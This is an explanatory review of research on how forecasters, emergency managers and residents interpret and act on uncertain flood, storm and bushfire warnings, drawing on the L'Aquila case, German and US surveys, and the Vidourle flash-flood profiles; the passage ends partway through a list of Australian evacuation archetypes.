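The Environment Agency tells emergency responders about even low probabilities of an extreme coastal surge, because they may need to mobilise up to five days ahead. Responders then scale their response up or down as the forecast becomes clearer. For river floods, the agency's guidelines told officers to show uncertainty in public messages by using "could" or "possible" for the worst case and "expect" or "probable" for the best estimate.

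Giving some users a percentage and telling others whether to act makes more sense than giving everyone the same kind of warning. Organisations with several possible actions and time to choose between them can use the percentage, and can agree thresholds with the forecaster in advance. A household with two hours' notice mainly needs to know whether to move. The forecaster still has to choose a threshold for that household, and should be able to state it.

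### The L'Aquila trial

Fear of blame can include fear of prosecution. The best-known example comes from the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, central Italy. Small tremors shook the city early that year, and experts on a government advisory panel, the Major Risks Commission, met on 31 March to discuss them. A week later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, of manslaughter. The trial judge, Marco Billi, held that they had failed in their legal duties and called their risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic" (ZME Science, 2015). He did not convict them for failing to predict the earthquake. In his view, their analysis had wrongly reassured residents (Skeptical Inquirer, *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists*, 2016). In a 943-page explanation,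 described by Physics World, he also criticised the defendants for taking part in a "media operation" that the head of the department had ordered.

The appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court acquitted him of manslaughter in 16 cases but not in the other 13. On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and the appeal court's conclusion that the crime did not exist for the six, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

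The only person left with a conviction was an official who had publicly played down the danger. The case gives officials a reason to be careful about turning an uncertain scientific assessment into a firm reassurance. It may also make scientists reluctant to advise governments at all, because the six spent about five years under investigation, on trial or in appeals before the courts cleared them.

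Fear of a similar prosecution does not explain well why forecasters hold back early flood warnings. The people prosecuted had allegedly made residents feel too safe. A forecaster who feared the same charge would worry more about missing an event than about raising a false alarm, and so would warn at a lower probability. With the European flood alerts, forecasters instead hesitated to warn.

The L'Aquila convictions in 2012 also came too late to explain the differing attitudes to false alarms and blame that Demeritt and colleagues had described among forecasters by 2010. Forecasters could already have feared other lawsuits, and the law differs between countries. But in the remarks that Arnal and colleagues quote, English officers speaking after the final L'Aquila ruling talked about politics, reputation, council budgets and whether a flood had followed their last warning, and did not mention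 prosecution.

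## How do emergency managers use an uncertain warning?

In interviews, emergency managers say they treat an early warning mainly as a reason to look for more evidence. Much of their response begins later, when emergency calls come in or staff can see the water rising.

### Looking for confirmation

Kox, Lüder and Gerhold interviewed 27 members of Germany's civil protection services between 2012 and 2016. In his doctoral thesis, *Perception and Use of Uncertainty in Severe Weather Warnings* (2018), which includes this study, Kox reports that the services mostly reacted to alarms and conditions on the ground, and seldom acted on a forecast in advance.

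Kox uses the interviews to sketch how the commander of a fire brigade control centre might follow an approaching storm. The commander reads the official forecasts, follows the media and looks at the sky. To check the forecasts, the commander may telephone a meteorologist or ask people in places the storm has already reached about the damage. Once the storm arrives, the commander learns from emergency calls where it is causing harm and sends crews there.

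Hoss and Fischbeck (2016) interviewed 17 American emergency managers in towns along rivers for *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers*. All those who used river forecasts knew that the forecasts were often very uncertain, but this was only one of many uncertainties they had to manage. They gathered a lot of information before forming their own judgement, and relied heavily on recorded data and on crews sent to monitor conditions.

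These checks add to the forecast because managers know the area and can work out what a predicted river level means for a particular street. But Hoss and Fischbeck point out that relying on recorded data and crews limits the benefit of forecasts made well in advance.

How much this matters depends on how long preparations take. In a separate survey by Kox of 161 people in German emergency services and related agencies, about half said their organisations needed less than three hours' notice, but the answers ranged from ten minutes to seven days. Germany's national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), issues official warnings at most 12 hours ahead, and a less certain weather watch 12 to 48 hours ahead. An organisation that needs two days therefore has to act on an uncertain forecast or start late, while a fire brigade that needs three hours can often wait for the warning, although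 forecasters may not be able to give even that much notice of a thunderstorm.

The American managers often kept their own judgement of the situation from the public because they feared liability claims and media backlash. A manager may therefore send crews to a street that is likely to flood without telling the people who live there.

### The probability at which German services prepare

Kox ran his survey online in September and October 2012. He recruited people through the weather service's contacts, who passed the link on to colleagues, so the sample was not random. Of the 161 who took part, 89 were firefighters, and most of the others worked for local, regional or state authorities. In one question, he asked how probable a violent storm the next day would have to be before they started to prepare.

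| Probability at which they would start preparing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 8% |
| 50% or 60% | 37% |
| 70% or 80% | 49% |
| 90% or higher | 6% |

No single percentage received more than 37% of the answers. If DWD warned only at 70%, the warning would come too late for many services that wanted to start at 50%. If it warned at 50%, more than half of the services would consider the warning premature.

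These thresholds look high for cheap precautions. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for a 70% chance makes sense only if preparing costs 70% of the loss it would prevent. The forecasters at the Colne Barrier settled on a threshold of 12.5% for checking duty rosters. But Kox did not name a particular measure, and some respondents may have been thinking of expensive ones, such as calling in off-duty crews. Early action can also leave a brigade short of people later. Kox gives the example of sending home crews who have been on duty too long, so that they are rested if there is a major fire the next day.

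Another explanation he suggests is that some people may have treated the percentage as a measure of how serious the consequences would be. Someone who makes this mistake would see a 20% chance of a devastating storm as a minor threat.

DWD's seven-day outlook added to the confusion by calling dangerous weather "possible", "likely" or "very likely" without giving numbers. On average, the respondents took these terms to mean 37%, 58% and 79%, but individual answers for each term covered almost the whole scale. Two managers who both wait for a 60% chance before acting could therefore respond differently to "likely".

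The survey also asked what kind of seven-day forecast people preferred, and 107 respondents chose a range of values, 48 chose probabilities and only 6 chose a single value. Yet 85% said they needed definite figures, such as the expected rainfall or wind speed, for their work. European flood forecasters had believed that civil protection authorities wanted a single, highly certain forecast. They were partly right about these German users, who wanted definite figures but were also willing to see the uncertainty a week ahead.

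### Probabilistic forecasts during two storms

DWD and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin later gave German emergency managers probabilistic forecasts and recorded how they used them. An online system called FeWIS Pro showed the forecasts, which covered wind, rain and thunderstorms up to 48 hours ahead. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes the system's five displays. A map and a bar chart showed the chance of passing a warning threshold, another chart compared that chance with what was normal for the season, and two more showed the likely range of wind speeds or rainfall.

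In October 2017, two severe storms, Xavier and Herwart, crossed Germany about three weeks apart. For each storm, the researchers studied the users whose areas it was expected to reach first. These users had 93 accounts for Xavier and 114 for Herwart, with colleagues in a control centre usually sharing one account.

Users began checking the forecasts about 24 hours before Xavier, before the first official weather watch. They were most active shortly before and during the storm. They were almost as active before Herwart as during it. Fundel and colleagues suggest that the damage from Xavier had made people more alert. Users may also have got used to the system, and two storms are too few to tell.

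Users opened the map most often in both storms. It showed which parts of their area were most at risk, which may have helped them decide where to send people and equipment.

In a survey of 100 users, 57% said forecast probabilities were useful in advance, while events were still uncertain, and 43% said they were useful during severe weather. In *How do emergency managers use probabilistic weather forecasts in different weather situations* (Fleischhut, Herzog and colleagues, 2019), users describe consulting the probabilities to decide whether to put crews on alert or add staff to answer emergency calls. One mentioned contacting the local water authority before a weekend when heavy rain was possible.

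Fleischhut and colleagues also counted 55,661 display selections by 820 shared accounts and tested how well people understood and used the displays. The most popular displays were not the most effective. Letting managers choose a format may therefore encourage them to look at the forecast without helping them read it correctly.

The study's strength is that it recorded behaviour during real storms. It shows that many managers will look at probabilities when they have them, even under pressure. But the records do not show whether managers who opened the maps acted earlier, for example by calling in a crew, or whether doing so reduced the damage.

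### The same risk in different words

The clearest evidence that wording can sway emergency managers comes from experiments that presented them with hypothetical floods. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues invited 1,350 US county emergency managers to take an online survey, and 231 responded. The respondents came from 29 states, with the Midwest overrepresented and the South heavily underrepresented. About 63% had at least ten years' work experience, and 79% had seen flooding within the past ten years.

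For each scenario, the survey software randomly divided the managers into four groups and gave each group a different version. The groups should have been similar on average, so large differences in their answers were probably due to the versions they read.

One scenario involved a three-month forecast of a destructive flood in a community of 1,000 homes. One group of managers read that "1 out of every 10 homes" could suffer severe damage if nobody acted at once, and a second group read that there was "a 0.1 probability" of such damage to homes. Two other groups read the same sentences with 9 out of 10 and 0.9. All four groups rated how likely they would be to activate a costly emergency plan immediately, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely). The table shows the share of each group that chose 5 or more.

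| Size of the risk | Worded as homes out of 10 | Worded as a decimal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% | 53% |

For a 10% chance, the published percentages imply that if every manager who read "1 out of every 10" were paired with every manager who read "0.1", the first would be more willing to act in about 60% of the pairs and less willing in about 25%. For a 90% chance, the difference between the two formats was smaller, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

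More worryingly, the table shows that among managers who read about homes out of ten, raising the risk from 10% to 90% hardly changed the share who were fairly likely to act. The share who chose one of the top two ratings rose from 40% to 54%, which is still a small effect for a ninefold increase in risk.

Wernstedt and colleagues treat each pair of wordings as equivalent, and suggest that the "0" in "0.1" may have made the loss seem less possible. But the wordings can also mean different things. "1 out of every 10 homes" sounds like a flood that damages 100 homes, while "a 0.1 probability" sounds like a flood that will probably not happen. A manager could reasonably act on one and not the other, so the managers' different responses don't show that they were bad at arithmetic.

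The scenario about gains and losses does not have this problem. One group of managers had to protect 100 homes, and chose between a plan guaranteed to save exactly 25 and a plan with a 25% chance of saving all of them and a 75% chance of saving none. Another group had the same choice described as losses. The safe plan was guaranteed to lose exactly 75 homes, and the gamble had a 75% chance of losing all 100.

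Of the managers who read about homes saved, 65% chose the guaranteed result, compared with 9% of those who read about homes destroyed. With 500 homes at risk, the figures were 67% and 11%.

Both plans save 25 homes on average, so neither is clearly better. But saving 25 of 100 homes is the same as losing 75, so a manager whose choice depends on the description is inconsistent. The result fits prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and give losses more weight than equal gains. People therefore tend to accept a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss.

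In a real flood, a manager who is told how many homes crews can save might choose to defend one street properly. If the briefing instead gives the number of homes they will lose, the manager might try to hold the whole flood bank and risk losing everything behind it.

*Managing wildfire events* (2011) tested 206 US Forest Service staff who had authority over wildfire management and found loss aversion among them, as among flood managers.

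### False alarms and missed floods

Wernstedt and colleagues also asked managers how they would feel after a decision that turned out badly. They told 55 managers to imagine spending a large part of the county's annual emergency budget because of a three-month flood forecast, and then seeing no flood. Another 62 imagined ignoring the forecast and then seeing a flood that might take the county a year or more to recover from. Of those who imagined the false alarm, 18% were worried about their jobs, compared with 64% of those who imagined the missed flood.

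In the model of a mayor's private threshold, someone who fears a miss this much more than a false alarm would act at a low probability. Many of the European flood forecasters had the opposite worry, that early alerts would prove wrong. This difference may come from the decisions the two groups faced as much as from their jobs. The American managers were spending their own budgets on preparations, whereas the forecasters risked a public mistake. Some of the managers' extra concern about a miss was also reasonable, because the ruined county in the survey was a much worse outcome than the wasted budget.

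Managers also seemed to expect the false alarm to affect others more than themselves. While 18% said they would be less willing to act on a similar forecast, 48% expected an unknown manager in another county to be less willing. Wernstedt and colleagues trust the predictions about others more because they suspect that managers gave flattering answers about themselves. Their explanation is plausible, but a guess about a stranger is weak evidence of what the stranger would do. After a missed flood, nearly everyone expected both themselves and others to be more willing to act.

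### Survey answers and real decisions

The managers in these scenarios seem much more willing to act early than those in the interviews. Even at a 10% risk, between 39% and 68% said they would be fairly likely to activate a costly plan on a three-month forecast. But in an earlier survey of 48 emergency managers in Oregon, Roberts and Wernstedt found that only two used seasonal climate forecasts to help them decide whether to act before a flood season. The forecasts should have been somewhat useful, because seasonal climate and flooding are strongly connected in that region.

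The Oregon managers were a different group, and may never have received a forecast as alarming as the invented one. But choosing a 6 on a survey has no consequences, while activating a real plan uses money and staff that the county may need for something else, and often requires an elected official's approval. Managers taking the survey also read how many homes were at risk, how large the risk was, and that they had to act immediately. In practice, a manager has to work out how many homes are at risk, and can usually wait for another forecast.

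The experiments are more reliable evidence of the effect of wording than of how often managers would act. Random assignment makes it likely that the wording caused the differences between groups, but the size of the effect in a control room is harder to predict. A manager who phones a meteorologist, checks a river gauge and talks to colleagues will get several descriptions of the risk, which might weaken the influence of any one of them. Colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes if they all start from the same briefing.

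Interviews have a different weakness, because people may remember their decisions as more careful than they were. The German usage records avoid that problem, but they don't show what users did after viewing the information. Wernstedt and colleagues noted that too few field studies had examined how emergency managers process uncertain information. Researchers would need to record what managers knew at the time, what they did and when, across many events, including those where no flood came.

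### What forecasters, officials and broadcasters think of each other

An emergency manager also has to guess what forecasters and broadcasters know and how they will behave. *Improving flash flood communication and decision making* (Morss, Demuth and colleagues, 2013) examines these assumptions in Boulder, Colorado, a city at high risk of flash floods that had not had a significant one for decades. The researchers interviewed six National Weather Service forecasters, six television and radio broadcasters and eight local public officials. The forecasters also took part in a group session.

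The researchers used "mental models" interviews, which explore how people think a hazard develops and what they believe others will do about it. They compared how the three professions understood flash floods and the uncertainty around them, how each handled warnings, and how each thought other people interpreted and used warnings. They then combined the answers into a single model of the warning system to look for similarities and differences.

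*Flash Flood Risks and Warning Decisions* (2015) concludes that the warning system would work better if the professionals had a clearer, shared understanding of the flood risk and of the system itself. It also recommends managing uncertainty across the whole system and telling the public more clearly who is responsible for what.

Those recommendations suggest that a warning could fail even if each profession did its own job well. Suppose a forecaster issues a cautious warning, expecting officials to add what they know about local bridges. The officials assume the forecaster has already allowed for the bridges, and the broadcaster reads the warning unchanged. Nobody tells drivers which crossing to avoid, even though the officials know. The English forecasting and warning officers had a similar problem, because both might correct the same error.

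Professionals also cannot assume that residents share their knowledge. A companion study, *Know what to do if you encounter a flash flood*, found that most of the residents interviewed had gaps or misconceptions in their understanding, including about how quickly flash floods develop.

The Boulder study had only 20 interviewees, all from one area, so it cannot show how common such misunderstandings are elsewhere. But it suggests a practical way to check for them, by asking each person in the warning chain what they expect the next person to do, and then asking the next person whether they would do it.

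### Whether experience or training helps

Many experienced American managers must have been influenced by whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Of the managers surveyed, 63% had worked for ten or more years. If they had all ignored the wording, the other 37% could have produced a difference of at most about 37 percentage points, but the actual difference was 56 points. Less experienced managers may still have been more affected. Wernstedt and colleagues did not report results by experience, and left open whether education or experience improves decisions.

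There is some evidence that frequent practice with quick feedback helps people use probabilities. Wernstedt and colleagues cite older experiments in which weather forecasters handled probabilities better than the general public. Forecasters work with probabilities every day and soon find out what the weather did. An emergency manager may deal with only a few serious floods in a career, and so has far less chance to learn from mistakes.

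A manager can also learn the wrong lesson from those few floods. Roberts and Wernstedt (2018) report in *Decision biases and heuristics among emergency managers* that county managers tended to judge a decision by how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. The researchers also found that a manager's choices depended partly on what neighbouring managers seemed to be doing, so one county's hesitation could spread to others.

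Researchers have done less to test training. Meteorologists at DWD teach firefighters how to use its information system and interpret the forecasts, but the German studies did not compare trained users with untrained ones. In Oregon, the managers who were able to use seasonal forecasts had worked in groups to clarify their goals, develop realistic options and tie the forecasts to specific tasks. The group work may have helped, but the keenest managers may have been the most likely both to take part in it and to use the forecasts.

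Wernstedt and colleagues recommend giving managers each forecast in several formats, such as a percentage, a frequency and a graph. Managers could also be told both how many homes a plan would save and how many it would lose. Nobody has yet shown that either step improves emergency managers' decisions in a real flood, but both would be easy to try.

Even good training would probably not make all managers respond alike. In *A Qualitative Examination of the Perception of Risk in Warnings for Severe Weather*, Simmons (2016) asked emergency management staff in two Midwestern states to read real tornado warnings from 2013 and 2014. How they saw the risk and what they would do depended on their trust in the source, job responsibilities, knowledge and personal experience.

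## Why do people in the same job respond differently?

England's duty officers did not all wait for the same signs before issuing a flood alert. Studies organised by job can record such differences, but they don't look for people who behave alike in different jobs. In *Stakeholders' issues for action during the warning process*, Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff (2013) looked for such people among those who deal with flash floods on the Vidourle, a river in southern France. They described five profiles and concluded that two forecasters in the same institution could fit different ones.

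### The Vidourle interviews

The Vidourle runs 85 kilometres from the Cévennes mountains to the sea at Le Grau-du-Roi, along the border between the French departments of Gard and Hérault. Its violent flash floods are frequent enough to have their own name, *vidourlades*, and local writers have written a good deal about their history. The researchers chose the area partly because it has a reputation for handling floods well.

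They spent 11 weeks there between October 2007 and September 2008 and recorded 93 interviews. They began with people who had an official part in warnings: weather forecasters at national, regional and department level, flood forecasters, civil protection staff, a local radio station, mayors, and a private company that advises town halls on when to activate their emergency plans. Referrals from these people, a method called snowball sampling, led them to dam monitors, rural police officers, farmers, and the flood observers the state had once employed to watch the river and report its level.

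Everyone answered the same questions, whatever their position. The two main questions were how they carry out a flood warning and what happened in 2005, when a major flash flood struck Gard in September. The list of questions did not mention uncertainty, because the researchers wanted people to describe their own problems first.

Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff then searched 72 of the transcripts for the word "uncertainty". They don't explain why they left out the other 21. The word appeared in only 12 interviews, and interviewees used it unprompted in just eight of those. It came up 55 times, but 27 of these uses were connected with the interviewer, who evidently did raise the subject in some conversations. Forecasters spoke most openly about uncertainty, but even they rarely meant a calculable margin of error.

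To find the profiles, the researchers coded each interview for what the person did and what got in the way. They then applied two statistical methods. Principal component analysis reduces many overlapping answers to the few dimensions on which people differ most. Hierarchical classification, a form of cluster analysis, starts with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.

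Hierarchical classification keeps merging groups until only one is left, so the researcher has to choose where to stop. The number of profiles, here five, therefore depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

### A forecast for the wrong place

The interviewees were troubled that forecasts often covered a different area from the one where they had to act. An orange alert, the second-highest of France's four levels, applies to the whole of Gard, while a mayor has to decide about a single stretch of river. Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff argue that this mismatch of scale is the real obstacle and matters much more than whether a forecast is 92% or 95% reliable.

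The contrast is a little too sharp, because a mismatch of scale also creates uncertainty. Suppose Gard has ten orange alerts, and floods follow somewhere in the department after eight of them, but on the Vidourle after only two. The forecaster has been right 80% of the time, although a mayor on the Vidourle has seen a flood after only 20% of the alerts. By the cost-loss rule, a town with an action threshold of 10% should still prepare at every orange alert, while a building contractor with a threshold of 50% should wait for more local information. Both need the 20% figure to decide, but the alert doesn't include it.

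Finer forecasts would help, but there are limits to how fine they can be. Lutoff, Anquetin and colleagues studied the 2005 flood in Gard. Their paper, *Forecasts, warnings and social response to flash floods*, points out that flash flood forecasts and warnings are highly uncertain because scientists do not completely understand how these floods form.

Counting the people who use the word "uncertainty" is also a crude way to find out whether uncertainty bothers them. Someone who says "we didn't know if it would reach us" is describing uncertainty without naming it, and the researchers acknowledge that some interviewees may have thought the subject lay outside the interview. On the Vidourle, 12 of the 72 interviewees used the scientists' word, which is useful for anyone who writes warnings to know, but the other 60 may still have been uncertain.

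In the Vidourle interviews, people with enough technical knowledge to interpret detailed information about uncertainty wanted it, so that they could judge the situation for themselves. Others needed someone to work out what the forecast meant for the place they were responsible for. Several research teams had earlier reported that people who manage floods want this detail, but most of those studies had interviewed people fairly high up in the decision-making process.

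### The five profiles

Translators understand the weather and the forecasting models, whether or not they are employed as forecasters. They worry that people without this knowledge will misread forecasts, so they spend much of their effort working out what the models' results mean for a particular town or task. The mismatch of scale does not hinder their own work, because they know what the models can and cannot show, but they see it as a problem for the people they advise.

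Navigators also have scientific expertise, but they work outside the river basin, at regional or national level. They work between two professions, such as forecasting and journalism, or research and day-to-day operations. They are critical of the tools everyone uses and try to improve how information reaches people. A Translator might help a mayor understand tonight's forecast, while a Navigator is more likely to be working on a better map for next year. Navigators see the mismatch as one of the basic problems of the whole warning process, though it doesn't hinder them personally.

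Managers are found almost anywhere in the warning chain, from the forecasting centre to the rural police. They know exactly what the procedure requires of them, do it, and expect others to do the same. If the information they are required to act on does not apply to their area, they lose their basis for acting. Managers question forecasts more often than anyone else, usually because the forecast covers the wrong thing or the wrong place, and less often because they doubt its accuracy.

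The Committed know the procedures as well as Managers do, but are willing to go beyond them. Other people recognise their experience of floods, and they rely heavily on those relationships. Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff compare the attitude of the Committed to a vocation. These people expect the forecast not to fit their stretch of river exactly, and they respond to this uncertainty by collecting information from several sources and checking it against what they can see.

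The last profile, the Vulnerable, consists mainly of people who live by the river. They can do little, and only close to home. They watch the water, exchange news with neighbours, take advice from local experts and wait for official instructions. None of them talked about uncertainty. They wanted to know whether the river would overflow. They could see that for themselves, but only when it was too late to do more than limit the damage.

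Some residents fit other profiles. One with long experience of the river may be Committed, and one who understands forecasts may be a Translator. The researchers also wonder whether the Vulnerable wait because they prefer to deal with floods that way, or because official warning systems have always treated them as people who wait. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, giving residents something definite to do earlier might change the profile itself.

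### One orange alert, five responses

In a hypothetical case, an orange alert for heavy rain covers the whole of Gard at 6 p.m. Two neighbouring towns on the Vidourle have identical emergency plans. Under these plans, staff check telephone lists and equipment during an orange alert. They close the riverside car park only when the gauge in their own town reaches 3 metres, or when the department's authorities tell them to.

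| Who receives the alert | Profile | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| A hydrologist who advises town halls | Translator | Studies where the rain is heading and telephones the towns below the wettest hills |
| A forecaster in the weather service's media team | Navigator | Tells radio listeners that the map covers the whole department, and notes the case for a map of each river |
| The mayor of the first town | Manager | Has the lists and equipment checked, asks whether the alert really concerns the Vidourle, and waits for the gauge |
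| The mayor of the second town | Committed | Has the same checks made, then telephones a farmer upstream and goes to look at the river |
| A resident of the first town | Vulnerable | Looks at the water, asks a neighbour and waits to hear from the town hall |

At 8 p.m. the farmer says that the river is rising fast, and the second mayor closes the car park at 8.15. The first mayor closes the car park in the first town at 10 p.m., when the gauge there reaches 3 metres. By then the water is already at the lowest row of cars.

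Both mayors knew that the alert might have nothing to do with their river. The first mayor was relying on it to justify the decision, and the plan offered no other basis for deciding once the alert looked irrelevant. Even if the farmer had also telephoned the first mayor, it might have made no difference, because the plan does not mention farmers. The second mayor had never expected the alert to be enough, so had already arranged to hear from someone upstream.

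The storm could easily have moved into the next valley after the farmer's call. The second mayor would then have cleared a car park unnecessarily, and the first would have looked sensible.

Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff favour the Committed, arguing that relying only on a plan weakens action and that experience combined with voluntary commitment is indispensable. But they did not measure whether Committed people acted earlier in 2005, or whether their towns suffered less damage. Following the plan also has advantages that are easy to miss in an interview about one person's work. The emergency services know what the first mayor will do and at what river level, whereas the second mayor is acting on a threshold that nobody else knows and on a memory of past floods that may be a poor guide to a larger one.

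A town could get much of the benefit of commitment by changing the plan. Suppose the first town adds a rule that staff close the car park when there is an orange alert and a gauge 15 kilometres upstream passes 2 metres. A Manager would then act at about the same time as the second mayor on every such night, even when the person with 30 years' experience is on holiday. The Translator could help choose the gauge and the level in the autumn, before the rain starts. Managers on the Vidourle turned to Translators and fixed thresholds when they doubted a forecast, so such a rule would suit the way they work.

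### Testing the typology

Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff present the profiles as ideal types, a concept they take from the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model that exaggerates certain features to make real cases easier to compare. It does not describe any particular person, and one person's behaviour may fit several profiles. A mayor might rely on experience when the river floods but follow the plan exactly for a chemical spill. A forecasting centre that classed this mayor as a "Manager" would correctly predict the response to only one of these emergencies.

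The paper does not report how many interviewees fell mainly into each profile, and refers readers to Créton-Cazanave's doctoral thesis for the statistics. The paper alone therefore doesn't show whether mayors split evenly between Managers and Committed or whether just one mayor differed from the rest.

Job and profile are also less independent than the conclusions suggest. Translators and Navigators both need expert knowledge of forecasting, which forecasters are far more likely to have than shopkeepers, and the Vulnerable are mostly residents. The best evidence that people in different jobs share a profile is that the researchers found Managers at almost every point in the chain. The Committed are harder to place, because in one passage they work directly in the basin or the department and in another they can be anywhere in the chain.

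The profiles are also hard to use as explanations of behaviour, because the researchers built them from what people said they did and what they said got in their way. Saying that a mayor waited because the mayor is a Manager is therefore nearly circular. A stronger test would assign people to profiles before a flood, using questions about their ordinary work, and then record what each person did and when. If the Managers stopped at the same point and the Committed did not, that would be evidence that the profiles can predict behaviour.

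People described the 2005 flood two to three years later, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who had telephoned upstream that night might remember doing so as a sound habit if the town flooded, and forget it if the town stayed dry. The researchers also collected four official reports on the flood and notebooks from three town halls. These could correct some of the memories, but the researchers built the profiles from the interviews.

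The sample probably favours people who take floods seriously. The researchers looked for people who took part in warnings, and interviewees suggested others who were known for doing so. A police officer who ignored the alert was unlikely to be suggested. The basin also has a long history of floods and a good reputation for dealing with them. A valley where nobody remembers a flood may have very few people known for their experience.

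In an earlier paper on the Vidourle, *Warning! The use of meteorological information during a flash-flood warning process*, Créton-Cazanave (2009) argued that forecasters, decision-makers, emergency services and residents have "quite similar practices" during a flash-flood warning. She was disputing the usual division between experts, who assess a danger, and everyone else, who acts on the assessment. Her claim is compatible with the five profiles if people differ mainly within each occupation rather than between occupations. But both papers concern the same river, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

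Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff say that researchers need to test the categories in other places. By 2013 two French projects were applying the method to different problems. PReDiFlood applied it to information about road conditions during unstable weather, and SLAMS to the monitoring and management of landslides. Such work tests the typology only if researchers derive the groups from new interviews, because sorting people into the five existing profiles would reproduce those profiles whether or not they fit.

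### Working styles among weather forecasters

In work published in 2004, the psychologists Pliske, Crandall and Klein found large differences among weather forecasters and described several styles of forecasting. The most skilled forecasters, whom they called intuitive-based scientists, pictured the weather vividly, kept revising a mental model of how it was developing, and were very good at recognising patterns.

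*How long does it take to become a skillful forecaster?*, a talk about meteorology students at the University of Washington, lists five types of forecaster from a 2007 article on the role of humans in forecasting. The last column of the table gives only a rough comparison with the Vidourle.

| Type of forecaster | How they work | Nearest Vidourle profile |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive scientist | Innovative, creative and decisive | Committed, with a Translator's technical skill |
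| Rule-based scientist | Relies on guidance, with little creativity or intuition | Between Translator and Manager |
| Procedure-based forecaster | Keeps to routines and adapts poorly to unusual situations | Manager |
| Procedure-based mechanic | Cares only about the format of the forecast and the deadline | A Manager who has stopped asking whether the forecast is relevant |
| Disengaged | Has little interest in the job | None |

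The American list of forecaster types runs roughly from best to worst, while the Vidourle profiles describe different positions and problems. A Manager on the Vidourle may be extremely conscientious, and complains about the forecast because it is no use for the task. The mechanic on the American list would send the forecast out on time and think no more about it. None of the Vidourle profiles describes someone disengaged, but that may simply reflect how the researchers found their interviewees.

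Some of these differences may reflect career stage. According to *Expertise in Weather Forecasting* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on expertise, novices follow rules, while experts apply their knowledge fluidly and flexibly. If so, a procedure-based forecaster may become an intuitive scientist with enough practice. The chapter adds that forecasters' learning depended heavily on their surroundings, and that whether they became experts depended on a strong personal identity as a forecaster. That identity resembles the sense of vocation among the Committed. Créton-Cazanave and Lutoff, by contrast, thought that Managers differed from the others less in their skills than in their personal and professional attitude, which more years in the post might not change.

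The workplace can also push people towards one style. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues) summarises a 2004 forum in Seattle attended by up to 200 people. Participants thought that forecasters who routinely studied past events improved, while those who relied mainly on computer guidance and concentrated on keeping up with new production procedures did not. Forecasters had also complained that producing graphics and text could take the place of studying the weather, so someone who spends a shift filling in forecast grids will look like a mechanic but might work quite differently with time to study an interesting storm. The evidence here is the opinion of people in the profession, and the forum did not measure anyone's forecasts.

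The job has changed since then. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, describe meteorologists who selectively edit computer-generated forecasts and spend more of their time helping users make decisions. They ask whether such editing is really forecasting. The old types may still exist in a new form, with some forecasters changing the computer's forecast when the radar looks wrong and others leaving it as it is. Testing this would require a study of current forecasters.

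Both studies support the conclusion that knowing someone is a forecaster does not tell you how they will handle a forecast that doesn't fit the situation. Pliske and her colleagues studied expertise among forecasters, while the other team interviewed people in different jobs along the Vidourle river. The bolder claim, that a forecaster may have more in common with a police officer than with another forecaster, rests only on the Vidourle interviews. To establish it, researchers would have to show that people differ more within jobs than between them, and neither study reports such a comparison.

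People's job titles still determine what they can do. French mayors are responsible for warning their districts, while a Committed resident who sees the river rising can move a car and wake the neighbours but cannot order anyone to leave. Before the flood season, a forecasting centre could ask each person it will have to warn what they would do if they had only an orange alert to go on. Some would say they'd ring someone upstream. Those who say they would wait need either a forecast for their own stretch of river or a plan that lists other reasons to act.

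## Which residents leave, wait or stay?

Most of the Vulnerable on the Vidourle, who watch the river and wait for instructions, are residents. Researchers who survey only residents find more variety among them. In the parts of Victoria, Australia, with the highest bushfire risk, some people plan to leave as soon as they hear of a fire, others plan to stay and fight it, and nearly half plan something in between.

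### From warning to action

The Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) describes how people get from a warning to an action. The American researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry published a revised version in 2012. Medina Morales, Indelicato and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic factors in the perception and understanding of weather warnings*, summarise it and a similar model in five stages:

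1. **Notice:** the resident receives the warning.
2. **Understand:** the resident works out what it means.
3. **Judge the threat:** the resident decides how much danger there is.
4. **Judge the options:** the resident compares the possible protective actions.
5. **Act:** the resident leaves, shelters or does something else.

Suppose a woman on the edge of a country town gets a text message at 2 p.m. about a fire ten kilometres away. She has to see the message, realise that the district it names includes her road, and decide that the fire could reach her. She then has to choose between leaving and staying to defend the house. If she decides to leave, she may still need an hour to find the cat and load the car.

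People can get stuck at any of these stages. Medina Morales and colleagues surveyed people at two universities in the Canary Islands, where 74% said they knew Spain's yellow, orange and red weather warnings. Yet 36% said they were confused about what to do after a civil protection bulletin, which announces that the authorities have activated an emergency plan. Publicising the colours more would do little to help people who already know them but are unsure what to do next.

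### How researchers sort residents into types

The best-known typology of residents comes from Australia. Strahan, Whittaker and Handmer (2018), in *Self-evacuation archetypes in Australian bushfire*, used data from 457 householders who had recently experienced a bushfire, in the hills near Perth in 2014 or near Adelaide in 2015. They described seven "archetypes":

- **Threat Deniers** do not believe a bushfire threatens them or their property.
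- **Responsibility Deniers** think protecting them is somebody else's job.
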